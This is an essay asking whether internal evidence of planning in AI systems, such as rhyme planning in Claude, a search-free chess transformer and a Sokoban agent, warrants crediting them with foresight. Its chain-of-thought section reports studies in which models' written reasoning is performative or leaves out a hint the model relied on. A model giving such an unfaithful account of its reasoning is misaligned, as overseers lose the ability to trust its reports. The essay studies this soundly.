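# Does evidence of planning inside AI systems justify crediting them with foresight?

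## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI system has foresight?

Foresight is the capacity to choose what to do now because of a represented future outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she expects rain in the afternoon is using foresight. A pine cone that closes its scales in damp air protects its seeds from the rain that often follows, but it lacks foresight because it does not represent the rain. Researchers have looked inside language models that write rhymes, a network that plays chess and an agent that solves puzzles, and they report internal states that represent later words or moves. If the reports are right, those states also affect what the system does before then. Whether this is enough to credit an artificial intelligence (AI) system with foresight is disputed.

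Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" rhymes well enough with "grab it" and suits a line about carrots, but a reader can't tell from the couplet when the model settled on the word.

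The model may have improvised, producing each step from what came before without using any representation of a later goal. It would then have written "His hunger was like a starving" because those words made sense one after another, and looked for a word that fitted both the sense and the rhyme only when it reached the end. Or it may have planned, forming a representation of "rabbit" before the line began, which then shaped the words leading up to it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead and found that it did.

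### What happens inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special characters such as the line break. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one token (for the couplet, always the most probable), adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model on this same task by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Commercial models then go through further training, but they still write one token at a time.

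A language model trained to predict the next word may still be able to plan, because writing one token at a time restricts only its output, not what it computes before producing each token. People also speak one word at a time. There is even some reason to expect training on next-token prediction to favour a little planning. Human poets often pick a rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it, so a model that has already worked out the likely last word should be better at predicting the words in the middle.

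The computation runs through a stack of layers, each taking in numbers from the layer below and passing new ones up. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, some layers process the information at each token's position, while others, the attention layers, carry information from one position to another. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. Any plan the model has for the couplet must be somewhere in these activations. The attention layers also make it possible for a plan to last, because something computed at the end of the first line can still be available when the model reaches the seventh word of the second.

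Activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron, or unit of the network, typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the technical study behind the couplet, found features by training a second network with 30 million of them to imitate part of what the original computes, then labelled them by looking at the texts that activate them. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a given output.

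A feature's label is an interpretation that can be wrong. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the model and for what the pattern stands for. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the mechanisms by which a trained network works. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle of a representation and what it stands for the content. Researchers who find a pattern that becomes active at the end of the first line still have to justify the claim that it stands for the word "rabbit" at the end of the second.

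Two kinds of tool are relevant to that second claim. The first is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the model's activations. If a probe could identify the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, the information would be present at that point, but the model might not use it.

To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In activation patching, they replace an activation with the one from a different input. In steering, they add or subtract a chosen direction, for example to weaken the representation of "rabbit" or strengthen that of another word.

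Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate the method on a geography question before applying it to poems. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had memorised the whole sentence from its training text. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas active on the way to the answer. When they suppressed those and instead activated features for California, which they had identified from a matching question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas step was therefore contributing to the original answer. They also report a shortcut from question to answer that runs alongside the two-step route. Two rival explanations can thus both be partly true of the same system, and this could also be the case for the couplet.

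### Two opposite mistakes

Students of animal behaviour met this kind of problem more than a century ago. Many of their early reports were anecdotes that tended to mix what the animal did with what the witness supposed it was thinking. *Building a science of animal minds*, by Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, describes one that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) criticised. An orangutan had untied three knots in a rope that was otherwise too short to reach a key, and the witness wrote that the animal recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". The witness saw the orangutan untie the knots but inferred that it recognised the obstacle, and another witness might not have drawn that inference. Reports on language models need the same care. Anthropic's statement that Claude began "thinking" of rhymes before it started the second line is an interpretation of the observation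 that certain features were active at the line break.

Morgan's remedy, now known as Morgan's canon, has become one of the best-known rules in psychology. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan wrote that we may in no case interpret an action as the outcome of a "higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". According to *Morgan's Canon* (Steward, 2018), his scale had instinct at the bottom, intelligence in the middle and reason at the top. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) explains that "intelligence" then meant little more than behaviour that shows some benefit from past experience. For example, the cognitive-science encyclopedia OECS recounts that Morgan's dog once lifted a gate latch with his head by accident, and eventually learned to open the gate that way. Accident and habit are enough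 to explain the trick, so under the canon we may not credit the dog with understanding latches, as a visitor who saw only the finished trick might.

In the 1903 edition of the book, Morgan qualifies the canon by saying that it does not rule out the higher interpretation of an activity if "independent evidence" has already shown that the animal is capable of such processes. Steward takes this to mean that the rule applies only where such evidence is lacking. Interpretability might supply evidence of this sort for AI systems. A feature for "rabbit" at the line break is a different kind of evidence from the couplet itself, and it seems to be what an observer of the couplet alone would lack.

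Morgan's qualification fits this case imperfectly, though. He was thinking of a creature already known to have the higher process, and of a particular act that might or might not have come from it. The evidence about the couplet bears directly on the act and less on the model that produced it. The qualification also only permits the higher reading, without showing that it is true. And Morgan's scale ranked mental processes that had evolved in animals. Calling planning "higher" than improvisation in a language model applies that ranking to a system that has no place on the scale, and in which the lower process may not be mental at all.

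Morgan's rule guards against giving too much credit, but the primatologist Frans de Waal worried about giving too little. At the research centre where he worked, a chimpanzee named Georgia would fetch a mouthful of water when she saw visitors coming, mingle with the other chimpanzees, wait with her lips closed, for minutes if necessary, and then spray the guests. De Waal thought she planned this. He says a behaviourist would reply that she planned nothing and that the visitors' surprise had simply rewarded the habit. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, de Waal (1997) coined the term "anthropodenial" for a "blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals", or to our own animal-like characteristics. Smits, in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, a critical review of a later book by de Waal, defines the term as most people now use it, as a refusal to recognise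 such characteristics before looking at the evidence.

The term can be stretched to cover someone who would deny that a language model plans, no matter what was found inside it. But only de Waal's warning against such denial applies to AI. His positive case depends on kinship. He argues that if two closely related species act in the same way, the mental processes underneath are probably the same too. A language model shares no ancestor with its users. It writes as people do because it learned from what people wrote, so similar behaviour is much weaker evidence of similar processes than it is in a chimpanzee. Even with apes, de Waal acknowledges, it isn't easy to decide whether to risk underestimating an animal's mental life or overestimating it.

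### The argument for crediting the system

With these pieces in place, the case for foresight in the couplet can run in five steps.

1. A sensible line with a rhyme at the end is what we should expect whether the model planned its last word or improvised it. The behaviour leaves a tie: the two explanations predict it equally well.
2. Where there is a tie, Morgan's canon favours the lower reading, which here is improvisation.
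3. Evidence from inside the model favours planning. A representation of the last word appears before the line begins, and when researchers alter it, the line changes.
4. That evidence is independent of the behaviour, so it meets Morgan's qualification and breaks the tie in favour of planning.
5. The system therefore deserves credit for foresight.

Parallel versions exist for the chess network and the puzzle-solving agent, with future moves in place of the rhyme.

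Someone could dispute step 1 and argue that better behavioural tests would show which reading is correct without anyone examining the model's internals. Williams and colleagues give this view some support. They accept that many different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so success at a task does not reveal how a model performs it, but they also argue that careful study of odd cases and patterns of breakdown can reveal evidence of a particular algorithm. Step 2 is less important than it seems, because steps 3 and 4 require only a question that behaviour has left open. A reader who would rather suspend judgement over a tie than favour the lower reading can still accept the rest of the argument.

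The claim that the supposed plans are mere correlations is an objection to step 3. A feature may become active, or a probe may succeed, because the first line of a couplet makes certain endings likely, even if the model doesn't use that information when it writes. Defenders of step 3 point to the interventions. This moves the dispute to step 4, because forcing a network into an artificial state may reveal what researchers can make it do rather than what it does without intervention.

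Step 5 needs the most justification. The first four steps concern one process on one occasion, while the fifth is a conclusion about a whole system, and it moves from evidence of planning to a claim of foresight. One objection is that the model has a plan but the foresight is not its own. On this view the foresight belongs to the training process, which favoured arrangements that prove useful later, much as evolution shaped the pine cone. The point is usually put using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "free-floating rationale", which means a reason that explains why a design works though nothing in the system represents it. Another objection is that the foresight in the couplet doesn't tell us much about the model as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their examples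 "existence proofs", drawn from a sample that the limits of their tools have surely biased.

One may also doubt whether discovering a system's mechanism could ever support a conclusion about its mind. Morgan anticipated this doubt. He imagined a chronometer that could reason and that studied the psychology of other timepieces by taking them apart. When it found works like its own, it inferred a psychology like its own. When it opened a kitchen clock, which ran on weights and a pendulum instead of a mainspring and a balance-wheel, it declined to give an opinion. Morgan had in mind insects and molluscs, whose nervous systems he thought so unlike ours that even a good view of them left him unsure what to conclude. A transformer is much less like a human brain than a bee's brain is.

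## What does foresight require beyond predicting the future?

Whether evidence of planning justifies crediting a system with foresight depends on how much the word demands. Researchers who study language models, game-playing agents, rats and people have all set requirements, and they have set them at different heights. From weakest to strongest, these are:

1. An observer can read a future event from the system's internal states.
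2. A state that represents the future event helps to cause it.
3. The same state also shapes the steps in between, so that they lead up to the event.
4. The system forms possible courses of action and evaluates them by their predicted consequences.
5. The system's choice adjusts at once when its goals or its circumstances change.

The order is rough, because a system may meet part of a later requirement without clearly meeting an earlier one.

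### Reading the future from a system's states

An observer can sometimes predict what a language model will do without the model foreseeing it, just as a passenger with a timetable can predict where a train will be at noon. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only ever prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. While it is printing 4, a probe could probably predict from its activations that 10 will come three steps later. But the model only has to add 2 to the last number, so it doesn't need to represent 10 until it gets there. The probe would succeed because each number in the sequence determines all the later ones.

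Several researchers have nevertheless treated this kind of success as evidence of planning. Dong and colleagues, for example, asked language models to write stories and probed the models' activations on the prompt for information about the upcoming story. Hanna and Ameisen object that these researchers look for signs of a goal but not for the reasoning towards it.

### Forward and backward planning

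Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. They consider a model that has received a text of n tokens and has an internal representation of some later token or concept, t. It plans only if it meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. In other words, t must lie beyond the very next token.
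- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce a context that "licenses" t, meaning words that prepare a place for it.

The number-printing model fails the test of forward planning because its state at 4 represents 4, not the 10 it eventually leads to.

A model can plan forward without planning backward, meaning that it can prepare a later word without using that word to choose the ones before it. Suppose it completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas", and if researchers removed it, the model might no longer produce "Austin" two words later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model can predict "is" without knowing the answer.

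Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence opening "Someone who handles financial records is" in their experiments. The natural ending is "an accountant", and English requires "an" before "accountant" but "a" before "bookkeeper". If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an", the later word has influenced the earlier one. This is backward planning, though over only two words.

Forward planning alone is not enough for foresight, because in the Texas sentence no present choice depends on the outcome. In backward planning, a present choice does depend on the outcome. The umbrella carrier also meets this requirement, if we take the outcome to be her arriving dry rather than the rain. The thought of arriving dry leads her to pick up the umbrella, which keeps her dry, whereas her thought of rain does not cause the rain.

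*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition, under which a model plans forward when it creates early representations that encode properties of a later word. The planning is "successful" only if these representations cause the word to appear and the words in between make it more likely. An advantage of this definition is that it allows for failed plans, as when someone packs an umbrella to stay dry but leaves it on the train. The disadvantage is that, without the causal requirement, forward planning is hard to distinguish from information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

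Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn the idea into a test. They find a feature that promotes a future word, weaken it at an early position, and let the model continue writing. They count the feature as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the future word changes, and the future word disappears from the output. If weakening the feature makes a difference only immediately before the future word, they call the process improvisation. They also keep a "can't say" category for cases such as a future word that already appears in the prompt, since the model may be attending to it there, or an intervention that reduces the output to nonsense.

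A line of verse can begin with "His" whatever word ends it, so this test can detect a plan only at words that depend on the ending. The test also counts any change in the intermediate words, but weakening a feature might disturb a line without showing that the original words were leading to a particular ending. Hanna and Ameisen's requirement that the context should license the later word comes closer to what we mean by working towards a goal, but they acknowledge that it is harder to measure, because the same words may suit many endings.

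### Evaluating a plan by its consequences

A model could settle on "rabbit" and build a line towards it without ever considering whether the result would be any good. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask for more. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions, and they say that an agent plans if it

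- forms plans,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- is influenced by them when it acts.

An agent meets all three conditions if it plans a direct route for a box, predicts that the route will leave the box stuck, and takes a longer way round. If it followed the direct route and got the box stuck, it would have formed a plan and acted on it, but we would have no sign that it had evaluated anything.

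Bush and colleagues' definition is a looser version of an older one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers have usually reserved "planning" for agents with an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. MuZero, a well-known game-playing system, uses such a model to search through possible continuations before it moves. The Sokoban agent has no such component. Bush and colleagues require only that an agent predict the consequences of its actions, by whatever method. This seems right, because if an agent has learned to make the predictions, it shouldn't matter whether an engineer designed a separate component to make them.

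Their definition also doesn't clearly require search, in which an agent compares several possible courses of action. An agent could form one plan, check it, find no fault and carry it out. Evaluation adds to backward planning by letting a predicted outcome count against a plan. Backward planning only works out how to reach a goal that is already set.

### Adjusting to change: a worked example

The strongest requirement on the list concerns what happens when the world or the goal changes. The successor representation stores predictions as a record of how often a system expects to visit each place in the future, and it meets only half of this requirement. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) studies it as a possible account of how brains make decisions.

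Suppose a system has learned its way around a small maze. Turning left at the start leads through A to X, where the reward is 10. Turning right leads through B to Y, where the reward is 1. There are at least three things the system might have stored.

A habit learner stores only a value for each choice, such as 10 for left and 1 for right. It has no record of where the values came from.

A successor learner stores the visits that it expects after each choice. In general, M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to place s′ after starting from s. Later visits usually count for less, but here every visit counts in full. The system multiplies the expected visits to each place by the reward there, R, and adds up the results:

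V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over all places s′.

For this maze, the successor learner keeps one row of M for each choice at the start. The row for left has one visit each to A and X and none to B or Y. The row for right has one visit each to B and Y and none to A or X. Since A and B hold no reward, the values are:

- Left: (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 10) + (0 × 1) = 10
- Right: (0 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 1) = 1

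A planner stores only single steps, such as "left leads to A" and "A leads to X", together with the rewards. When it has to choose, it chains these steps to work out where each option leads.

All three go left. Then the reward at X drops to 0. Each system learns this by being placed at X and finding nothing there, without making the journey from the start. The successor learner changes one number, R(X). Its value for left becomes 1 × 0 = 0 and its value for right is still 1, so it goes right on its next attempt. The planner also goes right. The habit learner still has a value of 10 stored for left, so it goes left.

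In the next test, the reward of 10 is back at X and all three systems have their original knowledge, but A now leads to Y and B leads to X. The systems again learn this only from the transitions they experience when they start at A and at B. The successor learner updates the visits it expects from A and from B. But it updates the rows for left and right only when it travels from the start, which it hasn't done, so those rows still connect left with X and right with Y. It therefore computes 10 for left and 1 for right, goes left, and ends up at Y with a reward of 1. The planner combines "right leads to B" with "B leads to X", goes right, and collects 10.

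| | Original maze | Reward at X drops to 0 | A and B swap destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Left | Right | Right |
| Habit learner | Left (10 against 1) | Left (10 against 1): wrong | Left (10 against 1): wrong |
| Successor learner | Left (10 against 1) | Right (0 against 1) | Left (10 against 1): wrong |
| Planner | Left (10 against 1) | Right (0 against 1) | Right (1 against 10) |

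In a maze this small, the successor learner could still choose correctly by looking one step ahead and using its updated expectations for A and B. Russek and colleagues let their simulated learner do this in larger mazes modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. When a reward appeared in a new place, the learner found the shortest path to it. When a barrier blocked the usual path some way from the start, it still headed for the barrier. The researchers found no parameter settings that would let it pass this second test.

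The successor learner is hard to place in any simple ranking of conditions for foresight. It represents future places, acts because of those representations, and compares left with right by their predicted consequences. But it did much of its looking ahead before the choice, while it was learning the maze. It is also doubtful that it has a plan in Bush and colleagues' sense, because its row for left includes visits to A and X but doesn't record which comes first.

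People don't perform like pure planners on tasks like the maze. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave volunteers tasks with the same structure. The volunteers adjusted both when rewards changed and when the routes between places changed, but they adjusted better to the change in rewards. A mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step planning fitted their choices better than either method alone. If foresight required adjusting fully to a change of route, some human decisions that we would ordinarily call foresighted would not qualify.

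Russek and colleagues also describe two intermediate methods. One recalculates the expected visits from single steps just before each choice, and the other updates its predictions by replaying past experiences between choices. With enough replay, a system may respond correctly to a change of route even if it looks ahead very little when it chooses. Adjusting to change is therefore stronger evidence that a system's predictions are flexible than it is of when the system made them.

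### What psychologists require of animals and people

Psychologists usually distinguish habit from something more like foresight in rats by asking whether an action is goal-directed, a standard that Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others developed. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that a goal-directed action must reflect knowledge of how it relates to its outcome, and that the animal must want the outcome when it chooses.

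Each part has a test. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes contingency degradation, which tests knowledge. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the rat presses. If the rat presses less, it has apparently learned that pressing no longer affects whether food arrives.

Devaluation is the test of wanting. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a version in which rats learn, in separate sessions, to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets them have as much as they like of one. Next, the rats are given both levers at once, but neither delivers anything, so they can't learn during the test which is worth pressing. They typically press more on the lever that used to deliver the food they haven't just filled up on.

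Even here, "at once" needs a qualification. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports an experiment in which hungry rats were trained on two actions, one of which earned sugar solution. When the rats later became thirsty, they worked harder for the solution only after they had drunk some in that state. They apparently had to learn what the solution was worth to them when they were thirsty. The fifth requirement should therefore apply only once a system has had a chance to learn about the change.

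The devaluation test corresponds to emptying X in the maze. A habit learner fails it, but a successor learner passes, as Russek and colleagues point out. So a rat that passes is relying on more than habit, but it may not be planning step by step. Russek and colleagues note that most of the evidence for planning in animals and people came from tests of this type.

The requirement that the animal want the outcome is hard to apply to AI. Training may leave a language model disposed to rhyme, but researchers can't sate it with rhymes as they can sate an animal with food. The nearest equivalent may be to change the instructions, for example by asking for a line that doesn't rhyme, and see whether the earlier words change too. That would test whether the model's steps depend on its current goal, but not whether it wants anything.

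Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) set a higher standard still in *The evolution of foresight*. They argue that memory systems differ in how flexibly they let an animal prepare for the future, and that the most flexible is episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's life. They treat it as part of a wider capacity for mental time travel, which also lets people imagine particular events that haven't happened yet. A woman who pictures herself soaked and cold at the bus stop this evening is using this capacity, but someone who only knows that November evenings tend to be wet may not be.

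A representation of "rabbit" at the end of a line of verse falls far short of this standard, since the model need not imagine any episode in which it writes the word. But the standard also excludes many humans. Undark's *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022), a review of a later book that Suddendorf wrote with Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley, notes that babies and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease can't travel mentally through time. Ainslie (2007), in *Foresight has to pay off in the present moment*, thinks that imagining the future is still not enough, because an imagined scene won't change what anyone does unless it also provides an incentive now. The point has some force, since a person can picture tomorrow's hangover in detail and still order another drink.

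### Which condition earns the word?

The lenient answer is that backward planning is enough. It meets the definition of foresight, since the system takes a present step because of a later outcome that it represents. Ordinary human foresight often involves little more. Maar and colleagues note that people plan ahead for the words they are about to say, even though their general ability to plan is limited. Someone who says "an" because they are about to say "accountant" doesn't usually compare several nouns and evaluate the consequences of each. If foresight always required such evaluation, much of what people do with the future in mind wouldn't count.

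Those who prefer a strict answer can reply that backward planning is too weak a test of foresight. Training might install a fixed link from a representation of "accountant" to the word "an", and a separate link for every other case the system handles well. Each link would pass the test, yet the system could do nothing with an outcome except follow the path that training had attached to it. On this view, the point of representing the future is to be able to reject a plan that turns out badly, and to find another when the goal or the route changes. Language models may also lack the resources for this. Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Kambhampati and others that a system that spends the same amount of time on every token can't do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues answer that simpler, rule-of-thumb planning remains possible, and that a rhyming line doesn't require much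 more. This answer supports the claim that such models plan, but leaves open the possibility that they don't plan in the strict sense.

Requiring a system to adjust fully to every change of route is too strict, because people don't reliably do that either. Imagining episodes and wanting outcomes may matter for a human kind of foresight, but neither is part of choosing a step because of where it leads. The worry about fixed links is more serious. A reasonable response is to require backward planning that still works when the goal changes. A test would give the system different outcomes to aim at, including some for which it is unlikely to have a ready-made path, and check whether its earlier steps change to suit them. A system that passes is using the represented outcome to select its steps.

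A drawback of this standard is that it may sound too generous, since the successor learner meets it, at least within its maze. We would have to say that the learner acts with foresight even when it goes left after A and B have swapped, although it has already learned, at A, that A no longer leads to X. We describe people in a similar way. People who know that a road is closed sometimes set off towards it because of an old expectation about where it leads, and we still say that they planned their journey, though badly.

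## Why does an AI system's behaviour leave the question open?

In the original maze, the habit learner, the successor learner and the planner all turned left, so someone who watched them only there could not have told them apart. The same difficulty arises whenever more than one mechanism could produce a system's behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block gives an extreme example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, where he imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour.

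Two people can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposes that a team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and records the list on tape. When someone types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. The machine has a sensible reply to anything the person might type, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

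Such a machine could also write couplets. Given the line about the carrot, it might return the line about the starving rabbit because a programmer had chosen "rabbit" and worked backwards from it. The foresight behind the line would then be the programmer's. Block objects to the table because somebody thought of each reply in advance. If the makers had instead given the machine general means of learning and solving problems, he thinks its intelligence would be its own.

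Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. He quotes a rough estimate that it would need 10<sup>1500</sup> strings of sentences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. This is a good reply, and the example does show that no amount of foresighted behaviour guarantees foresight. But it gives us no reason to think that a real network works like the table, since no network could store it. The serious alternatives to planning are mechanisms that a network could plausibly learn.

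### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess engines usually choose a move by searching through many possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer could play without this search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They trained transformers to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. To play a game, a program feeds the network each legal move in turn and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead itself.

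The largest network, with 270 million adjustable numbers, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that humans resign lost games and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required finding the entire sequence of moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero solved 95.6% using search.

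Memorisation can't explain these results, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared there. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluations. They also conclude that we should see large transformers as a way of approximating algorithms in general rather than as "mere" recognisers of statistical patterns.

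But a network can approximate the results of a search without searching. It may have learned which features of a position tend to lead to a win, much as an experienced player can see at a glance that a king is in danger. Alternatively, its layers may work through possible moves one after another. Ruoss and colleagues raise this possibility when they compare small networks that have different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. The network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the one with 8 solved 79.5%, and the one with 16 solved 81.3%. More layers would help a network look further ahead, but they would also help it recognise more complicated patterns.

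The network's most obvious weakness also leaves the question open. When it had an overwhelming advantage, it sometimes wandered between different ways of winning and never finished the game. This could reflect the lack of a plan, but it could also come from the training data, which scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. Even a network that could follow each line to the end would have had no basis for ranking the shorter one higher, and might have wandered in the same way. To prevent the wandering, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever it and the network both scored all five above 99%, so the games on Lichess did involve a little search.

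### A Sokoban agent that benefits from extra time

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) reports more suggestive behaviour in a Sokoban agent without a built-in world model, the type of agent that Bush and colleagues later examined. Guez and colleagues took what they call a "behaviourist" approach, which judges planning by what an agent does rather than by its inner workings. They asked whether the agent could cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra time to think, as we would expect of a planner.

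To test whether the agent benefited from extra time, researchers forced it to spend up to 10 steps at the start of a level on actions that had no effect. The puzzle stayed the same while the network kept computing. Its performance on levels of medium difficulty improved by about 5%, while a simpler network did not improve. A follow-up, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that extra steps helped more on levels with longer solutions. It also describes levels on which the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, but avoided the mistake when given six extra steps.

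An agent would behave this way if it needed time to finish a plan, but it might also do so if it had no plan and needed several rounds of computation to assess the puzzle. The network largely passes information between neighbouring parts of the board, so information about a wall on one side may take time to affect how it assesses a box on the other. The follow-up found that the benefit of extra time didn't track how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do on a level. That is evidence against the agent doing something like A*, but it could still be planning in another way.

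Block's table gives us a reason to sometimes deny that a network plans, even if it imitates a planner almost perfectly. Guez and colleagues might say that the distinction is unimportant, since they ask whether we should really deny that such a network plans. Bush and colleagues said only that the agent's behaviour suggests planning, and then looked inside it.

### Does a written plan settle it?

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, a practice known as chain of thought. A model asked to repair a program may write that it will reproduce the error, find the faulty function and correct it, and then do so. Being able to read such a plan might seem to remove any need to guess whether the model plans. Maar and colleagues call planning "explicit" when the plan is part of the output and "implicit" when it is only in the activations.

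A model writes a plan one token at a time, just as it writes a couplet, and its later behaviour may not depend on that plan. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. When the model takes the second route, the reasoning may look plausible without representing the computation that produced the answer.

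Experiments with hints suggest that models often take the shortcut. Researchers add a suggested answer to the question, then check whether the model adopts it and whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Maar and colleagues treat such cases as evidence of implicit planning, on the grounds that the model must already have had the answer when it wrote the reasoning that led up to it. But these cases may not show planning, because the hint is in the prompt and could influence each sentence directly, without the model representing the answer as something to work towards.

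A model's written reasoning seems to matter more when the question is harder. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought: using a probe on the activations, interrupting the model to make it answer immediately, and asking another language model to read the text so far and report any answer reached there. On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the interruption revealed the answer long before the text did. Much of the text was therefore "performative", meaning that it read like deliberation over a question the model could already answer. On graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates, particularly for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was still working out its answer as it wrote.

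Jia and Mu tested the influence of the text more directly. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. It then gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems, but 40.9% of the time on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The two sets had different types of error, so Jia and Mu also tested harder arithmetic problems with the same type of error as the school problems, a changed number. The model then went wrong 64.5% of the time.

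A low figure doesn't always mean that the model didn't use the text. Jia and Mu found that a model trained specifically to reason was less likely to follow the errors, and it may have corrected some of them. A high figure shows that the text tightly constrains what comes next, which Jia and Mu distinguish from whether the text reflects the model's internal computation. A model could depend on every written step and still leave out of the text something that influenced all of them.

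In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. Of the 1,000 recent papers on the subject that they analysed, about 21.7% relied on it for interpretation in ways that would fail if it did not reflect the model's actual reasoning. A written plan is therefore another piece of behaviour that needs explaining. We have to find out whether it guides the model's actions, just as we do with whether a feature for "rabbit" guides the words before the rhyme.

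If a written plan does guide a model's actions, it may itself amount to foresight. A traveller who writes an itinerary and consults it at each station is acting on a representation of where she wants to end up, even if she couldn't recite the route from memory. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chain of thought to human thinking out loud, in which the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. There seems to be no good reason to require the representation to be in the model's activations rather than in text it reads back. Nor should we require the model to have worked out the plan before writing it, since we don't require that of the traveller.

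Any credit for foresight would have to go to the model together with its text, and only if the model relies on the written plan. Researchers could test this by changing the destination in the plan and checking whether the model's next actions change to suit it. Jia and Mu's results make it plausible that models would sometimes pass. But Jia and Mu altered steps towards the answer to a question, and a step such as "6 × 7 = 42" doesn't represent a future outcome, so their results are only indirect evidence about plans for action.

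### What better tests can do

Behavioural tests can still rule out particular explanations. In the maze, removing the reward at X showed that the habit learner was not planning, and swapping the routes showed the same of the successor learner. Tests of AI systems can likewise change the goal, rules or difficulty of a problem so that a planner would behave differently from a specific alternative.

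Changing one detail of a problem can show whether an action depends on its consequences. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position in which a chess transformer advances a pawn to trap a white rook, which can't retreat because a white pawn stands behind it. If the white pawn is missing, the transformer no longer tries to set the trap. So it isn't simply advancing its pawn whenever a rook stands in front of it, but it could still be following a more detailed learned pattern that includes the white pawn.

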